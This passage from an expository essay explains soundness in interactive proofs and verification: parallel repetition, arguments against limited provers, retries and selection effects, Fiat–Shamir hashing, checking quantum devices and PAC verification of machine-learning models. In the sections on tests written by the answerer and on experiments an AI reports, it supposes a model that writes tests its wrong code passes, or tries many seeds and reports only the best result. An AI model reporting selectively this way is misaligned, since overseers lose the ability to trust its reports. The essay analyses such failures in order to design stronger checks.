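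Verbitsky used this argument in 1996, but the resulting general bound falls extremely slowly as the number of copies grows. It is roughly one divided by a function that grows even more slowly than the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of the number of copies to reach 1. That count is only five for $2^{65{,}536}$, which has nearly 20,000 digits. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing for any number of copies that a verifier could run.

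Feige also found a three-player game in which repetition is slow to take effect. One player, chosen at random, receives a 1 and the other two receive a 0. The two with a 0 must give different bits. At least two of the three players will have planned the same answer to 0, so they can win at most two times in three. Mittal (2025), in *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*, notes that the highest chance of winning is still 2/3 for three copies of the game, although later work proved that it eventually falls exponentially.

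Mittal also shows why a general bound is hard to improve. For every $q \ge 3$, there is a game with $q$ players and unlimited answer lengths whose $n$-copy value is exactly the largest share of words that a set can contain without containing a combinatorial line. Any better bound that does not depend on answer length would therefore improve the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

Most recent progress concerns particular classes of games. An important test case is the GHZ game, named after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger. Three players receive the bits 000, 011, 101 or 110 with equal probability, and each replies with a bit. They win if the sum of their replies is even for 000 and odd for the other three. No plan can win in all four cases. Each player receives a 0 in two cases and a 1 in two cases, so adding the replies over all four cases counts each planned reply twice and gives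 an even total. Winning every case would require one even sum and three odd ones, which add up to an odd total. The value is therefore 3/4, which the players reach if one of them always replies 1 and the others always reply 0.

Several results from 2025 and 2026 cover much wider classes:

| Result | Games covered | Bound on the value of $n$ copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* | A broad class that includes every "pairwise-connected" three-player game | One divided by a logarithm taken a fixed number of times |
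| Liu, Lovett and Mittal (2026), in *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* | All three-player games with the same possible questions as GHZ, whatever the winning rule | $e^{-n^c}$ for some constant $c>0$ |
| Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* | All XOR games, with any number of players | $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ for some $\varepsilon>0$ that depends on the game |

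A three-player game is pairwise-connected if, for any two players, any of their questions can be linked to any other by a chain in which the two players can receive each question and the next together. In an XOR game, the players win if their answers add up, modulo a prime number, to a target that depends on the questions. The GHZ game is an XOR game modulo 2.

Braverman and Minzer turn a game with $k$ players into one with $2k$ players that is at least as easy to win, however many copies are played. They bound the chance of winning the new game with repeated uses of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an argument that carries over from one copy to many. ChatGPT 6 helped them find the relevant literature on quantum games and proved that repetition lowers the error when a game's quantum value is below 1.

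This October 2026 result settles the question for XOR games but not for games in general. Braverman and Minzer report that the best result for an arbitrary game still showed only that its value tends to 0, and Liu and colleagues describe the general question as open even for three players.

### Provers with limited computing power

Even with a single prover, parallel repetition can fail to lower the error if the protocol is an argument, a protocol that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. *Does parallel repetition lower the error in computationally sound protocols?* (Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, 1997) gives examples of four-message arguments for which parallel repetition does not lower the error at all.

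Haitner (2009) explains their idea with locked safes. A safe represents a cryptographic commitment, which hides a value until the sender opens it and prevents the sender from changing it in the meantime. A simplified version of the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin, locks the result in a safe and sends the safe to the prover.
2. The prover sends back a different safe, which should contain the same result.
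3. The verifier opens its safe.
4. The prover opens its own safe, and the verifier accepts if the two results match.

An honest prover needs some way to learn the result, such as a spare key. A dishonest prover that lacks the computing power to break into the safe can only guess, so it passes with probability 1/2. The verifier must also make sure that the prover does not return the verifier's own safe or a disguised copy of it.

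Suppose two verifiers run the protocol with the same prover at the same time. The prover passes the first verifier's safe to the second, and the second's to the first. When the verifiers open their safes, the prover learns how to open the safes it handed over. Each verifier then compares its own coin with the other's. Both accept if the coins match and both reject if they differ, so the prover passes both copies with probability 1/2 without guessing either coin.

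This is consistent with the product rule for interactive proofs, which covers provers with unlimited computing power. Such a prover could break into the safe and pass a single copy every time. The error of 1/2 depends on the prover not knowing what is in the safe, and the prover can use the second verifier's safe to get around that. If the verifiers took turns, this would not work, because the prover would have to answer the first verifier before the second had sent its safe.

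The construction extends from two copies to any number $k$, giving a four-message argument whose error is 1/2 both for one run and for $k$ parallel runs. In *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (2007), Pietrzak and Wikström gave a single eight-message protocol whose error stays at 1/2 for every polynomial number of copies. Both constructions rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

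Parallel repetition does lower the error of some arguments. Bellare and colleagues proved this for arguments with at most three messages. It also lowers the error when each of the verifier's messages consists only of its latest coin tosses, as in Babai's Arthur–Merlin games.

Researchers prove such a result by showing how to turn an attack on many verifiers into an attack on one. The attacker imitates all the other verifiers and places the real one among them. Before each reply, it simulates many random continuations of the conversation to see whether the attack is still likely to succeed. This is easy if the real verifier's future messages are just fresh coin tosses. But if they depend on a result that the verifier has already fixed and kept hidden, the attacker does not know how to imitate them.

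Haitner, in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, repairs the problem by making the verifier slightly more lenient. In a protocol with $m$ rounds, the new verifier stops and accepts with probability $1/(2m)$ in each round. Otherwise it carries on as before. An honest prover does at least as well as it did originally, while a dishonest one gains a little. For example, a ten-round argument with an error of 1/2 would stop early with probability 1/20 in each round, raising its error to at most

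$$1-\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1{20}\right)^{10} \approx 0.70.$$

Parallel repetition of the modified protocol lowers this error at a rate that Haitner calls "weakly exponential". The attacker can now try out continuations in which the real verifier stops immediately, so the attacker has no hidden messages to imitate. Haitner proved that, for most positions of the real verifier among the copies, assuming that it stops hardly affects the attacker's estimate of whether the attack will succeed. Any efficient attack on many copies would therefore give an efficient attack that almost always succeeds on a single run, which the soundness of the single run rules out.

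Early stopping can also disrupt a particular attack, as the safes show. If one verifier stops before opening its safe, the prover cannot open that safe for the other verifier and so fails the other copy.

### What many passed checks are worth

In each of the following cases, a single check has an error of 1/2, and the verifier runs twenty copies in parallel:

| Kind of check | Chance of passing all 20 with a false claim, at most | Severity after 20 passes, at least |
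|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof with one prover | $2^{-20}$ | 0.999999 |
| Feige's game, with two provers | $2^{-10}$ | 0.999 |
| Four-message argument built to defeat 20 copies | 1/2 | 0.5 |

How much repetition lowers the error depends on how far the prover, or provers acting together, can make the checks succeed or fail as a group. If a tester knows only that each check passes a false claim with probability at most $e$, the chance that a false claim passes all of them could still be as high as $e$. Any number of passes then guarantees a severity of only $1-e$, the same as one pass. This applies to any set of checks that can fail together, including software tests and model judges. To assign a higher severity after a second pass, the tester needs a reason to believe that a false claim that passed the first check could still fail the second.

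## Who picks the test: fresh randomness, retries and second-hand reports

Every soundness bound assumes that the prover commits to a claim and a message before someone else draws the coins. If the prover draws the coins, or sees them before committing, the bound no longer applies.

Rabin's primality test shows how badly a test can fail when the person making the claim picks the test values. The number 2,047 is composite, but 242 of the 2,046 possible test values fail to reveal this. A hundred values picked at random would all fail with probability below $4^{-100}$. But someone who wants to pass 2,047 off as prime can choose a hundred of those 242 and publish correct calculations for each.

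Fixing the picks in advance doesn't help if the prover chooses the number afterwards. A tester who always used 2, 3, 5 and 7 would accept 3,215,031,751 as prime every time, although it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351.

### Why the order matters more than secrecy

In the interactive proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier must hide its coin flip, because a prover who saw it could repeat it as the answer. In sum-check, the prover sees every random number, but only after sending the polynomial that the number will test. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, call hidden coins private and open ones public.

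Goldwasser and Sipser's result, that public coins can do the work of private ones, is surprising because the graph protocol seems to depend on secrecy. Their method, which Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *6.841 Advanced Complexity Theory*, describe as approximate counting, gives the prover a different task. Take every graph $H$ that is isomorphic to $G_0$ or $G_1$, and pair it with each renaming that leaves $H$ unchanged. A path of four vertices has 12 labelled versions and each has two such renamings, which makes 24 pairs. A star has four versions with six renamings each, which also makes 24. There are therefore 48 pairs if $G_0$ is a path and $G_1$ a star, but only 24 if both are paths. The prover now has to show that the collection is the larger of the two:

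1. The verifier publishes a random rule that assigns every possible pair to one of 96 boxes, and names one box at random.
2. The prover sends a pair from that box, along with a renaming that turns $G_0$ or $G_1$ into $H$.
3. The verifier accepts if both renamings are correct and the pair belongs in the box.

With 48 pairs, the chance that the named box contains at least one pair is $1-(95/96)^{48}$, or about 40%. With 24 pairs, the chance is about 22%. The verifier can widen this gap by repeating the protocol and counting passes. The prover sees all the coins and may search without a time limit, but it cannot find a pair in an empty box. It could cheat easily if it named the box itself.

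For large graphs, a fully random rule would be too long to write down, so the verifier uses a short rule that is random enough. For other private-coin proofs, the prover shows in a similar way that many of the verifier's possible coin results would make it accept. The main drawback is that the honest prover's running time grows by more than any polynomial factor, according to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*.

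### Tests that the answerer designs

People often ask a language model to write a program and then to write tests for it, which gives the prover (the model) control of the check.

One task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a solution by the model CodeGen-6B that also rounds each number down, so that 2.5 becomes 2. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers, and no number of additional tests of that kind would expose the error.

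The soundness condition covers every strategy, and a prover who designs the tests can always choose ones that its false answer passes. The soundness error is therefore 1 however many tests there are, so the number of passes guarantees nothing by itself. Such tests may still be useful, because an honest model may write a test that reveals its own mistake, and a person who reads the tests may notice what is missing.

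A better procedure is for the model to submit the program before someone else draws the inputs. If one in ten of the tester's random lists contains a positive fraction, 50 lists will expose the rounding error with probability above 99%. The tester must still think to include fractions.

### What retries do to the error

Suppose a check accepts a false claim with probability 0.001 and the verifier draws fresh coins for every attempt. A prover who can try 1,000 times and show only a success will get a false claim through with probability

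$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

| Attempts | Chance that a false claim passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The claim has passed the test "at least one success in 1,000 attempts", which has a guaranteed severity of only 0.37, although a reader who sees only the successful run would calculate 0.999. Because one pass is enough, repetition raises the error instead of lowering it. The calculation is the same if the prover tries 1,000 different false claims once each and reports one that passes.

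Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effects" for choices of data, hypotheses or test criteria that violate the severity requirement, seriously alter it, or make it impossible to assess. In one of her examples, a medical trial finds no benefit from a treatment, so the researcher searches the data by age, sex, employment and so on until some group of treated patients does better than the controls. Mayo would ask how likely the search was to find such a group even if the treatment did nothing. She compares the researcher to a marksman who shoots and then draws a target around the closest bullet holes.

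Retrying is the same kind of search, but through runs instead of groups of patients. If the prover doesn't reveal how many attempts it made, the reader can't assess the test's severity without knowing which row of the table applies.

A verifier who can limit the number of attempts can compensate for retries by running more rounds. The chance that a false claim passes at least once in $N$ attempts is at most $N$ times the soundness error. Twenty rounds of the graph protocol have an error of $2^{-20}$, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is below 0.001. If the number of attempts doubles, one more round keeps the bound the same. Retries do no harm when the soundness error is 0. For example, when a program checks a written proof line by line, it doesn't matter how many failed proofs came before a correct one.

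### Sampling programs until one passes

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones, lack this advantage. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warned that these tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the consequences by having models write at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem. They checked the solutions with the standard tests and used the much larger test set HumanEval+ to decide which were really correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the standard tests. For many of these models, the share was so large that unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

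If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The models usually solved easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard problems, where wrong programs were more common.

Stroebl and colleagues report, for example, that 13% of the programs Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the harder problems were right. The tests passed all the right programs and, averaged over problems, 25% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts at hard problems, one would therefore expect 130 right programs and about 218 wrong ones to pass, so 63% of the passes would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues call the 75% rejection rate for wrong programs the tests' "soundness", but it is an average over one model's mistakes, not a bound that covers every wrong program.

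Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for such a procedure. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is right, $t$ the probability that a right answer passes, and $f$ the probability that a wrong one does. If the attempts at a problem are independent, and the system submits one of the passing answers at random, then $N$ attempts produce a right submission with probability

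$$\frac{tp}{A}\left(1-(1-A)^N\right), \qquad \text{where } A = tp+f(1-p).$$

$A$ is the probability that a single attempt passes. The fraction is the share of passing answers that are right, and the bracket is the chance that anything passes. More attempts increase only the bracket. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, and treating all hard problems as equally hard, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing passes |
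|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| 5 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 20 | 37% | 63% | less than 0.1% |

Iyengar also proves that, compared with a check that never accepts a wrong answer, an imperfect check reduces the chance of a right submission by at most $N$ times the average false-pass rate. The reduction is therefore small when there are few attempts and the check is strict.

The false-pass rate depends on who wrote the answers. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability, so a rate measured on one model's answers is a poor guide to another's. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have more wrong programs among their passes, because that share also depends on how often a model is wrong. Suppose a weak model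 is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With the false-pass rates above, and if every right program passes, about 12% of the weak model's passes would be wrong but only about 3% of the strong model's. These models are now old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the formula applies to any model.

Iyengar's results on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, suggest adjusting the strictness of the check to the number of attempts. A language model scored each proposed repair. With one attempt, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

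### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who tossed the coins. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way to turn a public-coin proof into a text that anyone can check later. They replaced the coins with a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a random-looking number. The prover hashes its own messages to generate the verifier's questions, then answers them. A reader can recompute the hashes and check the answers.

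*zkComposer* (2026), which uses the method for proofs about machine-learning models, points out that each hash must cover every earlier message from the prover. This makes the prover fix each message before learning the next question. Otherwise the prover could work out $r_1$ and then choose a polynomial to suit it, such as $59X + 23$ in the sum-check example.

Even when the hash covers everything, the prover can retry in private. In the same example, the prover wants to defend the false sum 4 over the field with 101 elements. There are 100 false first polynomials that pass the addition check and agree with the true one at exactly one point. A live verifier would let the prover try only one of them, with a 1/101 chance of a lucky pick. With a hash, the prover can work through all 100 and look for one whose hash is its own lucky point. If the hash behaves like a random function, the chance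 that at least one works is

$$1-\left(\frac{100}{101}\right)^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If none does, the prover can run a similar search in the second round for each first polynomial, and is then almost certain to succeed.

Designers therefore need a much smaller soundness error than they would with a live verifier. An error of $2^{-50}$ is tiny if the prover has one attempt, but a prover computing ten billion hashes a second can make $2^{50}$ attempts in about 31 hours. A prover with unlimited computing power could keep searching until it succeeded, so the hashed protocol is only an argument.

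The usual security proof assumes that the hash is a truly random function that everyone can consult. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) notes that soundness proved this way does not always carry over to real hash functions, but that cryptographers generally treat such a proof as strong evidence of security, good enough for many practical uses.

A more worrying example came in 2025, when Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that for every choice of hash function, there is some computation for which the hashed version of the GKR protocol accepts a false statement. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites this result as a reason to limit its guarantee to the interactive protocol. The problem is again one of order. The hash function is public before anyone chooses the claim, just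 as the picks 2, 3, 5 and 7 were, so the computation can be chosen to suit it. The result does not show that the method fails for the computations people usually want to check.

### Can a random test convince someone who did not run it?

Mathematicians use Rabin's test to find probable primes, but they don't accept it as a proof that a number is prime. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) argues that no aim connected with knowledge satisfactorily explains this. The aim of avoiding error doesn't explain it, because a long deductive proof can be less reliable than a short random test. Proving a large number prime by dividing it by every smaller candidate takes so many steps that a slip becomes more likely than an unlucky set of random numbers in Rabin's test. The wish to correct mistakes later doesn't explain it either, since a doubter can pick more random numbers and run the test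 again.

Easwaran proposes an aim he calls transferability, which Fallis had not considered. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. A published list of picks fails this standard because the reader cannot know that the author chose them at random. The author might have selected the picks to suit the number or, if the list was standard, the number to suit the picks. Readers can repeat the test, but Easwaran says they then have a different proof.

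Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that this standard would also exclude ordinary proofs. Mathematicians often leave gaps for readers to fill, and readers fill them in different ways. A reader can check that 3/10 is less than 4/13 by cross-multiplying or by comparing decimals, and nobody objects that these are different proofs. Jackson regards the author's list of picks as part of the proof's history, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma another way. The author passes on the claim that a number is prime and a method readers can use to convince themselves.

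A reader who draws new picks after the author has published the number gets the full bound of $4^{-k}$ for $k$ picks, however the author found the number, so Jackson is right about what readers can achieve. Easwaran is also right that the author's own picks guarantee nothing to a reader who distrusts the author. Both positions give a doubtful reader reason to run the test again.

The author could also make the report checkable by adapting Fiat and Shamir's method and hashing the number to obtain 50 picks. Every reader could then recompute the picks and repeat the test, trusting the hash function instead of the author. An author could still search for a composite number that passes with its own picks, but each candidate would pass with probability below $2^{-100}$, so even $2^{60}$ attempts would succeed with probability below $2^{-40}$.

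### Experiments that an AI reports

Scientific experiments have no equivalent of this. As Easwaran notes, readers must rely on the experimenter's word for what happened, and science accepts reports that are reproducible but not transferable. Jackson's distinction between history and knowledge also helps less here, because what happened in the laboratory is the evidence.

His reply does work well for experiments that people can repeat. Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 effects that don't exist, each with a 0.001 chance of a false positive, and reports one success. The report alone is poor evidence, because such a search yields at least one false positive 63% of the time. But if a person repeats the reported experiment once with fresh data, the false effect has a 0.001 chance of passing again. The rerun therefore has a severity of 0.999, however many attempts the AI made. This holds only if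 people don't also rerun the experiment until it passes.

The new data must really be fresh. Many computer experiments start from a seed, a number that determines all their random choices. Repeating an experiment with the AI's seed should give exactly the AI's result. A match shows that the report was honest but not that the seed was typical, because the AI might have tried 1,000 seeds and reported the best result. So the person should choose new seeds.

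Reruns can be expensive, and some are impossible. Easwaran mentions tests that destroy a unique meteorite and experiments that need the Hubble Space Telescope. When an AI files many reports, people can rerun the tests behind a random sample, chosen after all the reports are in. If five reports out of 100 are false and a rerun would expose any of them, rerunning 20 has about a 68% chance of catching at least one. Random checks discourage false reports, but they leave the other 80 untested.

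A rerun also repeats any flaw in the procedure. If the AI tested CodeGen-6B's function only on lists of whole numbers, people who reran that procedure with new random lists of whole numbers would see the function pass every time.

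## Soundness for claims about physical systems, data and forecasts

In the protocols described so far, the verifier could read the whole claim, including the graphs, polynomial or number it concerned, and had to trust only its own coins. Claims about a quantum device, a population of patients or next month's weather depend on facts that the verifier does not have. Researchers have still proved soundness for some of these claims, but only by letting the verifier rely on a small trusted instrument, some data of its own, or a limit on what the prover can do.

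### Experiments that nobody can predict

Physicists usually test a theory by calculating what should happen in an experiment and comparing that with the result. Aharonov and Vazirani (2012), in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, argue that this method fails for large quantum systems. Describing $n$ interacting particles can take $2^n$ numbers, which for 500 particles is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. Some predictions of quantum mechanics agree with experiment to about one part in $10^{12}$, but they concern systems simple enough to calculate. This kind of test could therefore miss a failure of the theory in large, complex systems. A quantum computer could calculate the predictions, but trusting its output would mean assuming the theory under test.

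Factoring avoids the problem. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of a large number much faster than any known method for ordinary (classical) computers. An experimenter who gives a number to a quantum device cannot predict the answer, but can check it by multiplying the factors the device returns. Anyone can do this on paper for $2^{67}-1$, even though finding its factors by hand is a huge task.

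Suppose a device factors a large number, and a verifier checks the answer by multiplying the factors. This check has a soundness error of 0 for the claim that the factors are correct. It supports the claim that the device exploits large-scale quantum effects only if no classical machine could have found the factors. That is a widely held conjecture about what a classical prover can do. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations* that a device with 100 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) is already too big to simulate, yet ordinary computers can factor any number that such a device could factor.

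In another kind of test, a device draws random samples that are hard for a classical computer to produce. Small, noisy devices can do this, but *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness* (2026) notes that checking the samples typically takes a classical computer exponential time. As of May 2025, according to *How to Verify that a Small Device is Quantum, Unconditionally* (2025), there was no convincing demonstration that was both feasible on existing machines and efficient to check on a classical computer.

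Aharonov and Vazirani propose a more general solution called interactive experiments. The experimenter acts as the verifier and the quantum system as the prover. The experimenter runs a series of related experiments, chooses some of the settings at random, and checks that the results are consistent with each other, rather than predicting one result. If they are consistent, the experimenter can conclude that the original result agrees with quantum mechanics. If not, either someone set up the system wrongly or the theory is false, and the protocol does not show which.

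The experimenter needs a protocol whose questions a real quantum system can answer. Sum-check can verify any efficient quantum computation, since all such computations fall within PSPACE, and its soundness would be adequate. But its honest prover has to count the solutions of logical formulas, which is probably too hard even for a quantum computer, so a working device would fail the test.

### A verifier with a few qubits

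Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban reported such a protocol in 2008, for a verifier that is classical except for a handful of qubits. Their simplest version builds on a way to store qubits with an untrusted company:

1. The verifier pairs each data qubit with a check qubit set to 0. It scrambles the pair with a secret operation, drawn at random from a finite set called the Clifford group, and sends the pair to the prover.
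2. When the pair comes back, the verifier undoes the scrambling and measures only the check qubit, which leaves the data undisturbed.
3. If the check qubit reads 1, the verifier rejects.

The prover does not know which operation the verifier used, so any tampering acts on the unscrambled pair like a random error. About half of these errors flip the check qubit. With $e$ check qubits in each block, the verifier accepts altered data with probability at most $2^{-e}$.

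To run a computation, the verifier asks the prover for the qubits that the next step needs, unscrambles them, carries out the step, scrambles them afresh and sends them back. It never holds more than three qubits at once, but it does all the computing, and the prover only stores qubits. Aharonov and colleagues also give a second protocol, in which the prover does the computing. The verifier encodes the data in the values of low-degree polynomials, multiplied by secret plus and minus signs. The prover can carry out the steps on the encoded data without knowing the signs, while the verifier keeps track of how its secret key should change. After the verifier has sent the encoded qubits, the two exchange only classical messages.

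Their theorem concerns the claim that a given quantum computation outputs 1 with probability at least $1-\gamma$, against the alternative that this probability is at most $\gamma$. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, with $\gamma < 1-\varepsilon$, a verifier whose number of qubits grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ can check the claim with a completeness error of $\gamma$ and a soundness error of $\varepsilon+\gamma$. Both errors include $\gamma$ because quantum computations are random, so even a perfect run can give the wrong output. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, an accepted claim has a severity of at least 0.989, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

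The verifier has to trust its own few qubits. Aharonov and Vazirani also assume that the general mathematical framework of quantum mechanics describes every system involved, including the prover's. The verifier is still protected if the prover's device is noisy or loses its quantum behaviour as it grows. But the theorem would not apply if large systems obeyed entirely different mathematics, so the test is proven to be severe against every failure within the framework, but not against a failure of the framework itself.

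Noise is a problem for completeness, because an honest but imperfect machine might fail the second protocol. Aharonov and colleagues claimed that this protocol tolerates faults, but later withdrew the claim.

### A verifier with no quantum equipment

Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, removed the need for trusted qubits by assuming a limit on the prover's computing power. The protocol assumes that no quantum computer can efficiently solve the "learning with errors" problem, which is to recover hidden numbers from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors.

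From this problem Mahadev built functions that send exactly two inputs to each output, or nearly so. A quantum computer can hold both inputs in superposition, a combination of the two, but it cannot find both of them. The verifier can, because it has a secret key. In outline, the protocol works like this:

1. The verifier sends the prover a function for each qubit it wants measured.
2. The prover prepares a quantum state, combines each qubit with the inputs of its function, measures the function's output, and sends that output to the verifier. This commits the prover to the state.
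3. The verifier chooses at random between a test and a measurement.
4. In a test, the prover must send an input that gives the output it reported. In a measurement, it measures its qubits in a way that destroys any record of which input it held, and the results come out garbled so that only the verifier's key can decode them.

The verifier needs two kinds of measurement. For some qubits, it sends a function with only one input per output, so it can use its key to read an ordinary 0 or 1 from the commitment itself. The prover cannot tell which kind of function it has received, so it does not know which measurement the verifier needs.

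Mahadev proved that a prover who always passes the tests must produce results that no efficient observer can distinguish from measurements of some quantum state. The verifier can therefore rely on the untrusted device to make measurements. The verifier then converts the original claim into a list of conditions on a quantum state, much like the conditions "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" in the PCP theorem, and uses measurements to estimate how well the prover's state satisfies them.

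The result is an argument rather than a proof, because a prover who could solve learning with errors could cheat. A way to solve it discovered ten years later would not help a device that had already answered, but nobody can be certain that the device's builder did not have one at the time. The protocol has four messages, and parallel repetition does not always reduce the soundness error of four-message arguments. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) proved that parallel repetition reduces the error to a negligible level for a modified version of this protocol.

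According to *Noise-Robustness for Delegated Quantum Computation in the Circuit Model* (2025), it was still unknown in November 2025 whether a classical verifier can check every efficient quantum computation without such an assumption. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) gives some reason for hope by constructing a problem that a quantum computer can solve and prove to a classical verifier, with soundness against unlimited provers, even though the problem lies far outside the classes that contain all earlier examples. But both parties need access to a specially designed oracle, a black box that instantly answers certain questions, so the result does not show what is possible without one.

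### Checking a model without repeating the work

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a machine-learning model that is right 80% of the time. The buyer can check that figure easily, because by Hoeffding's inequality about 1,060 fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. But the buyer also needs to know whether 80% is good. It might be the best that any model of its kind can do on noisy data, or an equally simple model might reach 95%.

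A proof that the seller ran the training program correctly would not show that the model is good. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out that the seller may have used skewed data, and that even flawless training on good data can produce a poor model. They therefore defined PAC verification, a kind of proof about the model itself, named after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning.

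Fix a class $H$ of possible models. A model's loss is the probability that it mislabels a random example from the population, and a model is $\varepsilon$-good if its loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest that $H$ allows. The verifier must meet two conditions for every population:

- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model with probability at least $1-\delta$.
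- **Soundness:** with any prover, the verifier either rejects or outputs an $\varepsilon$-good model, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The soundness error is therefore at most $\delta$. The probability is over the verifier's random examples as well as its coins.

The hard part is showing that no model in $H$ is much better. For simple classes, the prover can do this by pointing out contradictions in the data. Suppose each model in $H$ picks a threshold and labels everything below it 0 and everything above it 1. The prover claims that 10% of all examples lie below 0.4 but are labeled 1, and another 10% lie above 0.6 but are labeled 0. A threshold low enough to get any of the first group right gets the whole second group wrong. Every model in the class therefore has a loss of at least 10%, and the verifier can check the two percentages with a modest number of examples.

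### How much data the verifier needs

A verifier with no data of its own cannot check such claims. Suppose it accepts a model from an honest seller with probability 0.95. A dishonest seller can invent a population for which the same model would be good and then answer as the honest seller would. The two conversations are identical, so the verifier also accepts the bad model with probability 0.95, however many coins it tosses.

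Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved how much data the verifier needs. Their theorem uses the VC dimension of a class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It reads as follows:

There are constants $C, c > 0$ such that, for every $\varepsilon$ in $(0,1)$ and every class $H$ with finite VC dimension $d$, if an interactive proof system PAC verifies $H$ for all distributions with accuracy $\varepsilon$ and $\delta = 1/3$, then the number $m_V$ of independent labelled samples that the verifier uses satisfies

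$$m_V \ge \frac{C\sqrt{d} - c}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one population, every label is a fair coin flip, so every model has a loss of 1/2. In another, each input has a hidden preferred label that appears slightly more often, so the best model has a loss slightly below 1/2. The verifier must distinguish these populations. A prover cannot reduce the number of samples this takes, because the verifier already knows the distribution of fair coin flips and could simulate the honest prover itself.

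A verifier working alone learns nothing from one label per input, because a hidden preference shows up only when an input repeats. Among $m$ random draws from $d$ inputs, about $m^2/(2d)$ pairs match, so repeats start to appear when $m$ is around $\sqrt d$.

Mutreja and Shafer also gave a protocol that matches this dependence on $d$. It is for models that label a point 1 if it falls in any of up to $d$ chosen intervals between 0 and 1. The prover divides that range into about $d/\varepsilon$ pieces and sends a table of how the examples and labels are spread across them. The verifier tests the table against its own samples, then uses it to find a good model. The figures below leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show only rough proportions.

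| Party | Samples needed | For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learning alone | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Verifier in this protocol | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 32,000 |
| Honest prover in this protocol | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The buyer needs about a thirtieth as much data as someone starting from scratch, but an honest seller may need a million times more. The arrangement makes sense only if the seller can get data much more cheaply than the buyer.

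Savings this large are not always possible. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed classes for which the verifier needs about as many samples as a learner, at least if it must output a model from the class. But Gur, Jahanara and colleagues showed in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they assume that each input always has the same label, which rules out the coin-flip population.

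A verifier with only random examples can also use a learning method that needs the labels of particular inputs. In a protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier asks the prover for those labels and mixes in inputs whose labels it already knows from its own examples. The prover can't tell which inputs these are, so it risks being caught whenever it lies.

All these results hold only if the verifier's samples are correctly labeled random draws from the population that matters to the buyer, and the seller did not choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using such protocols to check some scientific studies with less new data than a full replication would take, but someone would still have to collect that data independently.

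### Why structure is easier to prove than its absence

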